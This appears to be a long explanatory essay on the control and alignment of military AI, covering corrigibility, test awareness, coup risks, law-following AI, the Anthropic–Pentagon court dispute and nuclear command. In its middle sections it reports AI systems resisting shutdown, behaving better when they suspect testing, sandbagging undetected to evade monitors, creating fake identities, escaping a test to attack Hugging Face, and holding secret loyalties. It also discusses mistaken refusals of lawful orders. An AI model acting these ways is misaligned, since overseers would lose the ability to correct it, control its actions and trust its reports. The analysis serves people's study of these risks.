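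Baum and colleagues distinguish immediate from distant reasons to explain why tracking is hard for AI agents. A self-driving car may respond to immediate reasons by braking and merging correctly, yet ignore a distant one, such as its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. A weapon could likewise spare every school bus and still wreck the ceasefire talks that its government cares about most. Human subordinates learn distant reasons through training, conversation and years in an organisation. Baum and colleagues think people must spell them out for an AI agent in advance, in an agenda of rules, constraints, values and conditions for handing a decision back to a person. Afterwards, people inspect the agent's logs and revise the agenda. This resembles the "command" model, but it depends on alignment, because the agent must follow the agenda even when nobody is monitoring it.

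Kozlovski adds that reasons don't always favour one option, which complicates both fields. An attack at dawn may be safer for a commander's own soldiers and an attack at noon safer for nearby civilians, with neither clearly better overall. A system that understood all the commander's reasons would still have to choose between the two times, so an army has some reason to keep a person in the decision even when the system is well aligned.

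Being able to switch a system off also matters for both control and alignment. An off switch is enough for a naval gun, because the gun can't interfere with it. A more capable system might, like the imaginary drone that attacked its operator. Researchers call an AI system *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, in which such a system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite ordinary incentives to resist. In their fuller account, it also avoids deceiving its programmers, reports or repairs a broken off switch, and builds only corrigible systems.

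Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out what a useful off switch requires. They measure outcomes by their value to the human, with zero as a neutral level, and set three conditions:

- The system is *obedient*, meaning that it always shuts down when the person tells it to.
- The system ensures that the person is *vigilant*. A vigilant person requests shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected value than stopping, given the information they have and how the system actually behaves.
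- The system is *cautious*, meaning that the expected value of shutting it down is at least zero.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions has an expected value of at least zero. Whenever stopping is better, the person requests it and the system obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The system therefore does at least as well on average as if it always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down has an expected value of at least zero.

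The proof shows that obedience achieves little by itself. A targeting recommender that hides a school from the officer may stop instantly when told to, but it fails the second condition because the officer has no reason to tell it to stop. A missile-defence gun can fail the third condition during an attack, because the crew could lose their ship if they switched it off. An army that comes to depend on an AI system in this way may be afraid to switch it off, even if the switch still works.

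Training a system to accept correction is also difficult. One method gives the system the same reward whether or not it is shut down, so it gains nothing by influencing the decision. The imaginary drone would get as many points for a vetoed strike as for a completed one, and would gain nothing by attacking its operator. But Carey and Everitt note that such a system may have no incentive to maintain equipment used only for shutdown, so the drone might leave a broken radio unrepaired. In 2023 they knew of no method that worked across plausible toy examples.

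Their framework also formalizes the case of a system that is aligned but not controlled. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user tells it, but it still shuts down whenever it should because it has worked out what the user really values. Few people would want a weapon like that, even if it always made the right choice, because nobody could correct it if it were wrong.

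Human control of a very capable system requires some alignment, because the system must not interfere with its off switch and must tell the truth to the officer overseeing it. Alignment also depends on control, since developers can fix a model with bad aims only if it doesn't resist.

### Why misalignment is more than unreliability

Armies have long experience with unreliable machines. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot battery's software kept it from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Engineers can find such an error by tracing the program's rules, which they can't do with a neural network.

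CNAS argues that misalignment adds three problems. First, better technology can make misalignment worse. An unreliable targeting system becomes more reliable as its capabilities improve, but a system that has learned to attack the wrong things becomes better at finding them.

Secondly, tests can fail to show that a system has learned the wrong goal. CNAS gives the example of an AI agent that researchers trained to reach a coin in a video-game obstacle course. The coin was always at the far right, and the agent reached it every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and no test with the coin at the far right could have revealed the difference. CNAS thinks a military system might similarly learn to win battles without regard for escalation, since an exercise may never make it choose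 between winning and avoiding escalation.

Third, errors can accumulate. Suppose a supply planner misjudges an army's fuel needs by one tonne a day. If it guesses too high as often as too low, the errors mostly cancel out, typically leaving a total error of about 10 tonnes after 100 days. If it always errs in the same direction because it is optimising for the wrong thing, the total is 100 tonnes. CNAS adds that a misaligned system is more likely to work against attempts to correct it.

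The first two problems can affect a simple image classifier as easily as a general-purpose model. A system can resist correction only if it understands something about its own situation, as large language models increasingly do. CNAS notes that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, showed a strong tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown.

CNAS expects alignment to matter more as AI models improve. Organisations now limit what AI systems can access, but a capable model for intelligence analysis is more useful with more data, and a capable planning model is more useful when connected to command systems. CNAS therefore expects pressure to relax these limits to grow with the models' abilities, making trust in a model's aims the main constraint on its use.

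### Models that behave better when they suspect a test

A language model can often detect when someone is testing it. CNAS reports that on some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often.

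According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, so that awareness explained only part of the improvement in its behaviour. An army would still want to know how large that part was, because the results of its acceptance tests would depend on both the model's aims and its ability to recognise a test.

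Newer models behave better in tests but are harder to assess. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, improved on Sonnet 4.6 by most alignment measures, but also mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

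The same document describes Astra as harder to monitor. Developers look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. Astra has more control over these notes than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because it so often recognised the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

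Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute ran a harder test, simulating conditions like those of recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked real systems. Astra wrote malicious code for a software project outside its task and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers, sometimes even when its instructions explicitly denied it internet access. The institute cautioned that Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might behave better in reality. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers overstepped their limits after wrongly stating that parts of a real environment were simulated. A model used in war could likewise mistake a real operation for an exercise.

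CNAS wrote in March 2026 that misalignment had so far been more severe in experiments than in actual use. The attack on Hugging Face that July began when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this largely to agents trying to cheat on their tasks, a habit that training had reinforced. Some of the agents noted in their reasoning that their actions were arguably unauthorised, but carried on. Because the test had reduced safeguards, it doesn't show how often a released model would do the same. But OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The incident is probably the clearest real example of a system that was neither aligned nor controlled.

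### Why ordinary alignment training fits military work badly

AI companies have mostly trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. CNAS points out that military work regularly requires the opposite of each. A model may have to withhold information from a user who lacks the right clearance, help to deceive an enemy, or plan an attack that kills people.

Removing the three traits altogether would be dangerous, because the model could then lie to the army's own officers. An army needs a model that can be secretive or deceptive, but only when someone with authority permits it. This is harder to train than general honesty, because the right behaviour depends on who is asking and what they have authorised. Developers have begun to write detailed specifications that rank sources of authority. Whether a model should also be able to refuse an authorised order is a separate dispute.

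Bad behaviour can spread beyond the setting in which a model learned it. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks became more likely to sabotage and deceive in other settings. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented much of this spread, apparently because the training no longer taught them that they were breaking rules. A military model that learns to deceive an enemy with explicit permission might likewise stay honest with its own side. But a result about cheating at programming may not carry over to war, and CNAS says there has been only limited research into whether military settings make models misbehave more.

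CNAS gives two reasons to think military AI systems might behave in unintended ways. War produces situations unlike the training data, and enemies deliberately create more of them. Models also learn from fiction, which includes many stories of military AI systems turning on their operators, and there is some evidence that such stories influence how models behave.

### Alignment as a test of military readiness

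The Pentagon rates new technology on a readiness scale from 1, where scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked in operation. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that this scale works badly for AI. A target-recognition system could succeed in a field demonstration, reach level 7 and still fail in fog.

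They propose five additional criteria, each with a minimum standard that a system must meet before deployment. The first is alignment, which they define as consistency with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set. Their example is a loitering munition that respects no-strike zones and ceasefires and doesn't "creatively" look for targets beyond its authorisation. Testers would put the system through many scenarios designed to provoke forbidden actions, and it would fail if it took any. The other four criteria are well-founded confidence from testing, oversight throughout the system's life, suitable data, and trained users.

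Making alignment a separate criterion is useful because a weapon can hit what it aims at almost every time and still aim at the wrong things. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that deciding how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement, and they call complete assurance "arguably impossible" in open-ended settings. They also acknowledge that strict constraints may make a system less effective.

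A clean test record can prove only a little about how often a system will fail. If a system passes *N* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*N*. After 1,000 clean simulated missions, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 30 violations in 10,000 real missions. This estimate also assumes that real missions resemble the simulated ones, which the coin experiment gives reason to doubt.

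Browne and Bailey limit their proposal to narrow systems, such as target recognition and route planning. This avoids the problem of test awareness, since an image classifier does not recognise when it is being tested. But the Pentagon is also adopting general-purpose models, and a model that recognises a test could pass it without being aligned.

Commanders might also waive the standard. Browne and Bailey would let an army deploy a system that only partly meets a criterion if the need is urgent, the shortfall is known, and the army takes steps to reduce the risk. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 already leans toward accepting such shortfalls, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

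CNAS recommends supplementing alignment testing with a test that assumes the model is misaligned. A team of people plays the part of a model working against its operators. The team has the access the real model would have, such as email accounts or code repositories, and looks for ways to do harm without being caught. This tests the controls around the model, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model behaves well during the test. But the test is reliable only if the team is at least as resourceful as the model, which will be harder to arrange as models improve.

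## Whose orders a military AI should follow, and when it should refuse

Browne and Bailey count a weapon as aligned if it keeps to the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that its commanders set. A weapon can pass this test while carrying out a commander's criminal order. Suppose a colonel orders a squadron of drones to attack a column of refugees. The drones identify the refugees correctly and kill them, and would have turned back if the colonel had cancelled the order. The attack is a war crime, even though the drones were reliable, aligned with their user and under human control throughout.

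Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) also warns that an obedient AI system may be more dangerous than a rebellious one, but its examples are systems that take a badly chosen goal too literally. Those systems are misaligned, whereas the drones in the example above do exactly what the colonel intends.

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders is criminally responsible unless he had a legal duty to obey, he didn't know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The threat of prison doesn't deter a drone, so this rule would not stop it from carrying out an unlawful order. The officer who gave the order would still be guilty, but a court could punish him only after the killing, and only if it could bring him to trial.

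Aligning an AI to its user therefore can't replace law. Either the law has to restrain the user, or the system has to have limits that the user can't remove.

### Soldiers' refusal as a check on coups and atrocities

In October 1956, an Israeli border police battalion received orders to shoot Arab villagers who broke a curfew, including people still on their way home from work who hadn't heard of it. In the village of Kafr Qasim, one platoon obeyed and killed nearly 50 people. Officers in several neighbouring villages had the same order but let the residents go home. The outcome in each village depended largely on the officer in charge. If copies of one AI model had been in charge instead, they would probably all have obeyed or all have refused.

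Refusals have also stopped coups. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha Group declined to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and enough of them refusing can bring him down. Once AI systems can do their jobs, he no longer needs their consent. The paper describes several ways in which a small group could exploit this:

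- A head of state could insist that military AI systems put his commands first, despite legal limits that exist on paper.
- Someone at an AI developer could give models a secret loyalty. The models would appear to serve the army that bought them, pass its tests, and act for their hidden master at the decisive moment.
- A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and planning the coup.

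Coup plotters wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces didn't intervene.

Human refusal is a less dependable check than the Moscow story suggests. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and the army went in under other commanders. Soldiers also carry out coups, usually by following their officers against the government. An AI force that reliably refused to take part in coups or massacres would be safer than most human armies.

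A military AI will refuse only what its training leads it to refuse, whereas a human recruit arrives with a conscience, however unreliable. Someone therefore has to build the refusal in, and the leader who commissions the system may be the person it ought to restrain. For now, drones need many people to fuel, arm and launch them, and any of these people can refuse. The case for building refusal into AI gets stronger as armies automate those jobs too.

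Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups. They also want independent auditors to check AI systems for secret loyalties, and safeguards to keep any small group from controlling too much of a country's military AI. Anthropic included a rule like the first in the constitution it published for its general-access Claude models in January 2026. The company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has traditionally needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

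### The proposal for law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue more generally that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gave the order. They call an agent that would break the law for its master an "AI henchman".

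O'Keefe and colleagues don't think it is enough to punish an AI agent's master after the agent breaks the law, because government officials often have some immunity from lawsuits and an American president can pardon people who commit federal crimes. They would therefore have governments require evidence that an agent follows the law before deploying it in such a role. They would also give AI agents legal duties of their own, which doesn't require giving them rights.

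They choose law over ethics because citizens disagree deeply about morality, while legislatures and courts give them a public way to settle what the law is. The proposal has also become more practical because language models can read statutes and reason about how they apply. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code, which works for a speed limit but badly for a vague word like "reasonable".

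An order to attack refugees is an easy case for a model meant to refuse unlawful orders. An order to attack a bridge that carries both ammunition trucks and ambulances is harder, because competent lawyers can disagree about whether the attack would be proportionate. A model that refused whenever it was uncertain would be useless in war, and even a small rate of mistaken refusals would cause trouble. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and that a model refuses 95% of unlawful orders but also 1% of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would wrongly refuse about 100 and rightly refuse at most one. These rates are invented, but any army whose model refused 100 lawful orders for each unlawful one would soon look for a way to turn the refusals off.

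The Rome Statute suggests a partial answer. A model could refuse outright only manifestly unlawful orders and refer doubtful ones to a second officer or a military lawyer. This would fail to prevent some crimes, but it would keep refusals rare enough that people would take them seriously.

It is harder to decide whose reading of the law the model should follow. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that waterboarding was not torture. A model would have had to either accept this advice or put its developer's view of the law above that of the government's lawyers. Courts can settle such questions, but usually years later. A regime that controls the legislature can also change the law before giving the order, though O'Keefe and colleagues' rule would at least force it to do so in public.

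A model that follows the law can also lack the facts it needs to judge an order. A user could divide an unlawful operation into harmless-looking tasks, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, and give each to a separate copy of the model. An enemy might fake signs of civilians around an artillery position to make the model refuse a lawful attack. Following the law is also a form of alignment, so developers would have to train models to do it and test whether they do, even though models can often tell when they are being tested.

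These objections tell against relying on law-following AI alone. They don't do much to defend a model that would attack the refugees.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

In 2026 a dispute about limits on military AI reached the American courts. It was about a company refusing to permit certain uses, not an AI refusing an unlawful order. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon would obey the law as the Pentagon understood it.

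The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Anthropic's terms for these agencies allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited uses including mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In July 2025 the Pentagon nonetheless gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

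That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The objection to weapons was mainly about reliability, so better models could in principle remove it.

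Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

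The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a private company, and commanders need to know before an operation what their software will do. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon can be lawful without a person approving each attack, so Anthropic's terms ruled out something that American policy allows. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that a memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.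 Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

Anthropic answered that a supplier knows its product's failings best and may decline to sell it for a purpose the supplier considers unsafe. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Such a refusal is a weak check on a government by itself because, as Hegseth pointed out, the government can buy elsewhere. But the supplier refuses openly, and the customer learns of the refusal before depending on the product.

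### The two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because disputes under the laws behind them go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

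| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Retaliation for Anthropic's speech | Yes | No, the cause was the refused contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless, if it was an error |
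| Result | Pentagon loses | Pentagon wins |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but she objected to the penalties, which in her view punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She reasoned that if officials had feared sabotage, they would not have threatened to declare Claude essential to national security days earlier, or kept negotiating a contract afterwards. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

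The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, Bot Mutiny reports. Its own decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology trade association, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. By that definition, a developer that trains a model to decline certain tasks is manipulating it. Katsas wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

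Henderson thought the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deliberate subversion through deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### The fear that a defence system will fail to engage

The majority's practical worry was that a weapon might not fire when its crew needed it. According to MeriTalk, Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists government requests that Claude had already refused, involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described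 violence.

How convincing this is depends on how a supplier's limit takes effect. If the Pentagon broke the terms of a contract, Anthropic could sue, but the contract itself could not stop a launcher, and Lin found that Anthropic couldn't enforce the terms technically or even see how the Pentagon was using Claude. A remote switch could stop a launcher, but Anthropic said it had none, and Lin found it undisputed that the company had no backdoor access to models in use. A trained refusal, by contrast, is part of the model and takes effect without anyone at the company having to act.

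The appeals court relied on the fact that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude. A copy the Pentagon has already installed doesn't change, so engineers can test it before they trust it. But the Pentagon will want newer versions, and the court said the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

This is a real risk, since a model that has learned to avoid helping with violence may refuse a legitimate military task that resembles it. Still, the refusals that PJ Media lists concerned analysis and documents, not control of a weapon such as a missile battery. The government's concession also matters here, because every supplier trains its models and any of them could refuse at a bad moment, so excluding one company doesn't remove the problem. If a weapon has to fire within seconds, the sensible response is to test the exact version of the model that will run it and keep a simpler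 system as a backup.

Katsas also acknowledged the danger of unconstrained models. In his closing paragraph, which RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reproduces, he called two prospects deeply sobering, that of overly constrained models shutting down during an operation and that of unconstrained models "hallucinating inappropriate targets for lethal military force". He left the balance to the President and the Secretary of War. The court therefore decided who may choose between those risks, without finding that refusals are more dangerous than mistaken attacks.

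This reasoning could cause problems for law-following AI. If motive doesn't matter, training a model to refuse war crimes is also "manipulating" it. The Pentagon has asked only for lawful uses, so it could hardly object to that training openly. But a developer and the Pentagon might disagree about whether a particular kind of strike is lawful, and a developer that trained its own answer into the model would risk the treatment Anthropic received.

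Neither ruling has ended the dispute. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors do no business with Anthropic. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the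 case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Sources disagree even about which uses Anthropic restricts. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC in November that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. But RedState's account of the case lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted.

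### Open refusal and hidden underperformance

When a model refuses an order, the commander knows and can give the task to a person, use other software, or reconsider the order. If the model appears to cooperate but secretly does the job badly, the commander doesn't know to do any of these things.

GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI's researchers told it to evade their monitors. A model might also do this without being told to, if its training had given it doubts about a task.

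Suppose a military model had doubts about a planned strike and deliberately produced a slow, clumsy plan. The officer would probably blame the difficulty of the task. If the strike were a war crime, the poor plan might save lives, and people under brutal regimes have often resisted by working badly because open refusal could get them killed. But the model's doubts could just as easily be mistaken, and nobody could correct them without knowing the model was holding back. Hidden underperformance also ruins the evidence an army uses to decide whether to trust a system.

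The appeals court also feared a weapon that fails to engage. Anthropic announced its two restrictions, so a buyer could plan around them or go elsewhere, but a commander can't plan around a tendency to refuse that no test has revealed. An army that punishes suppliers for limits they disclose may therefore be discouraging the less dangerous kind of failure.

An AI's open refusal is useful only when somebody has time to respond to it. If a ship's gun has five seconds to stop a missile, a refusal to fire is as bad as a mechanical failure. For such weapons, the navy and the supplier have to agree on any limits before they install the software.

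Another approach is to put human control first. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task. This guards against a model that overrides human judgement with its own, but it offers less protection against the colonel, who may be the authorised person. A military AI could combine human control with law-following by treating orders to stop differently from orders to attack. A drone could always accept shutdown and still refuse to fire on refugees, since doing nothing in that case would harm nobody. This doesn't work everywhere, because the leader of a coup might begin by ordering the capital's air defences to shut down. For such systems, an army could require a second officer, outside the first one's chain of command, to confirm a shutdown order.

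## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

The case for limiting AI's access to weapons is clearest for nuclear launch, where a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a rule would have to cover few governments and few machines. Those governments also have selfish reasons to obey it. Leaders who take great care that no general can start a nuclear war alone are unlikely to give that power to software, and each has reason to fear a rival's automated launch system.

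*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea have not. But the decision comes near the end of a long series of steps, and armed forces are more likely to use AI in the earlier ones.

### From the sensors to the launch order

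In simplified form, the chain has six steps:

1. **Sensors.** Satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and radars pick up the missiles some minutes later.
2. **Warning.** Software compares the signals with those of known launches and raises an alarm if they match.
3. **Assessment.** Officers judge whether the alarm is real, who fired and what the missiles will hit.
4. **Advice.** Commanders present the leader with a few possible responses, mostly planned long before.
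5. **Decision.** The leader chooses one, or chooses to wait.
6. **Launch.** Crews check that the order is genuine and fire.

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take half that or less, so an American president might have ten minutes to decide whether to launch.

Even if a law banned AI from the last two steps, software could still show the president, for example, a 97% probability of attack, a count of 180 incoming missiles, a recommendation for the second of three responses, and a countdown with seven minutes left. The president would formally decide, but would have no time to examine the estimate and, because of automation bias, would be unlikely to reject it.

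Even with good warning software, most alarms would be false because real attacks are so rare. If the chance of a real attack were one in 1,000 each year, and the system detected every attack but also produced a convincing false alarm once every 20 years, any given alarm would be 50 times as likely to be false as real. These numbers are invented, and the odds of a real attack rise in a crisis, but that is also when officers are most likely to believe a false alarm. Developers also have no recordings of a large nuclear attack to train the software on, so they would have to rely on test launches and simulations.

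AI could make some of the early steps safer. Better software might recognise a false signal that older software misses, or process the data faster and leave people more time to think. A ban covering the whole chain would prevent these benefits, so the harder task is to decide what people must still be able to check for themselves.

### Petrov and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He reported a malfunction. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had been only about 50% sure. The satellites had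 registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

Petrov's job was to assess warnings of an attack, and he had no power to launch anything. A government could therefore replace him with software and still keep a promise that only people decide to use nuclear weapons. That software might do well if it had learned what sunlit clouds look like, or if it always waited for radar to confirm an attack. But the Soviet engineers hadn't anticipated the clouds, and a machine-learning system can likewise fail on something missing from its training data. Petrov could doubt the whole system, partly because he had an idea of how a nuclear war would start.

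Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles wouldn't always have worked. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack, the size Petrov would have expected of a real one. Someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Officers discovered the error by checking the satellites and radars directly, which showed no missiles. That check works only while people can reach the sensor data without going through the software that summarises it.

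The Soviet Union built Perimeter to address another danger, an attack that would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. It entered service in 1985, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officials. By their account, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. It would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and ground tremors, and check whether the links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire special rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it.

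Perimeter therefore had a person in the loop, and its conditions were simple enough to need no AI. It would have complied with a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. But the bunker crew would have known little beyond what the sensors indicated and could not have consulted their leaders, so they would have had few ways to find out if the sensors were wrong.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the attack proved real. Without it, the leader might have felt forced to launch at once. This is a good argument for a system that gives leaders more time to decide, but it holds only if the crew can recognise a false reading. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

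### What the nuclear states have promised

The wording of the promises determines which steps of the chain they cover. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, collects the texts in its fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Who and when | Key words | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Political control; earlier steps not mentioned |
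| Britain, France and the US, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Critical actions from warning to launch |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decision |
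| US, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Warning to launch, less precisely |
| Russia, 2026 (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

The agreement between Biden and Xi doesn't cover warning, assessment or advice, so either country could replace an officer like Petrov with software without breaking it. The August 2022 commitment is much stronger because it also covers "informing" decisions, which was the purpose of Petrov's report. But each government decides for itself which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean an officer glancing at a screen.

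The American wording has also loosened slightly. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised a person in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In its 2026 report, the Trump administration promised one "in all cases" but left out the reference to critical actions. A single person somewhere in the process might satisfy the newer wording, though officials may not have intended any change.

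China went a little further in a November 2025 white paper, which calls for people to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. Pakistan says it supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear states to endorse the principle.

American law on the subject is weaker than people sometimes assume. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", according to the unofficial copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The section names three areas where AI might do so: the functioning of the weapons, the checks that confirm an order came from a real commander, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

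The phrase "in execution of" covers what happens after the president decides. The section doesn't separately require people to assess a warning or prepare the president's options, and it contains no penalties or outright ban. Congress even encourages the use of AI in these earlier steps, stating in the section that AI could make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient, provided that the armed forces take particular care not to let it compromise the most critical weapons.

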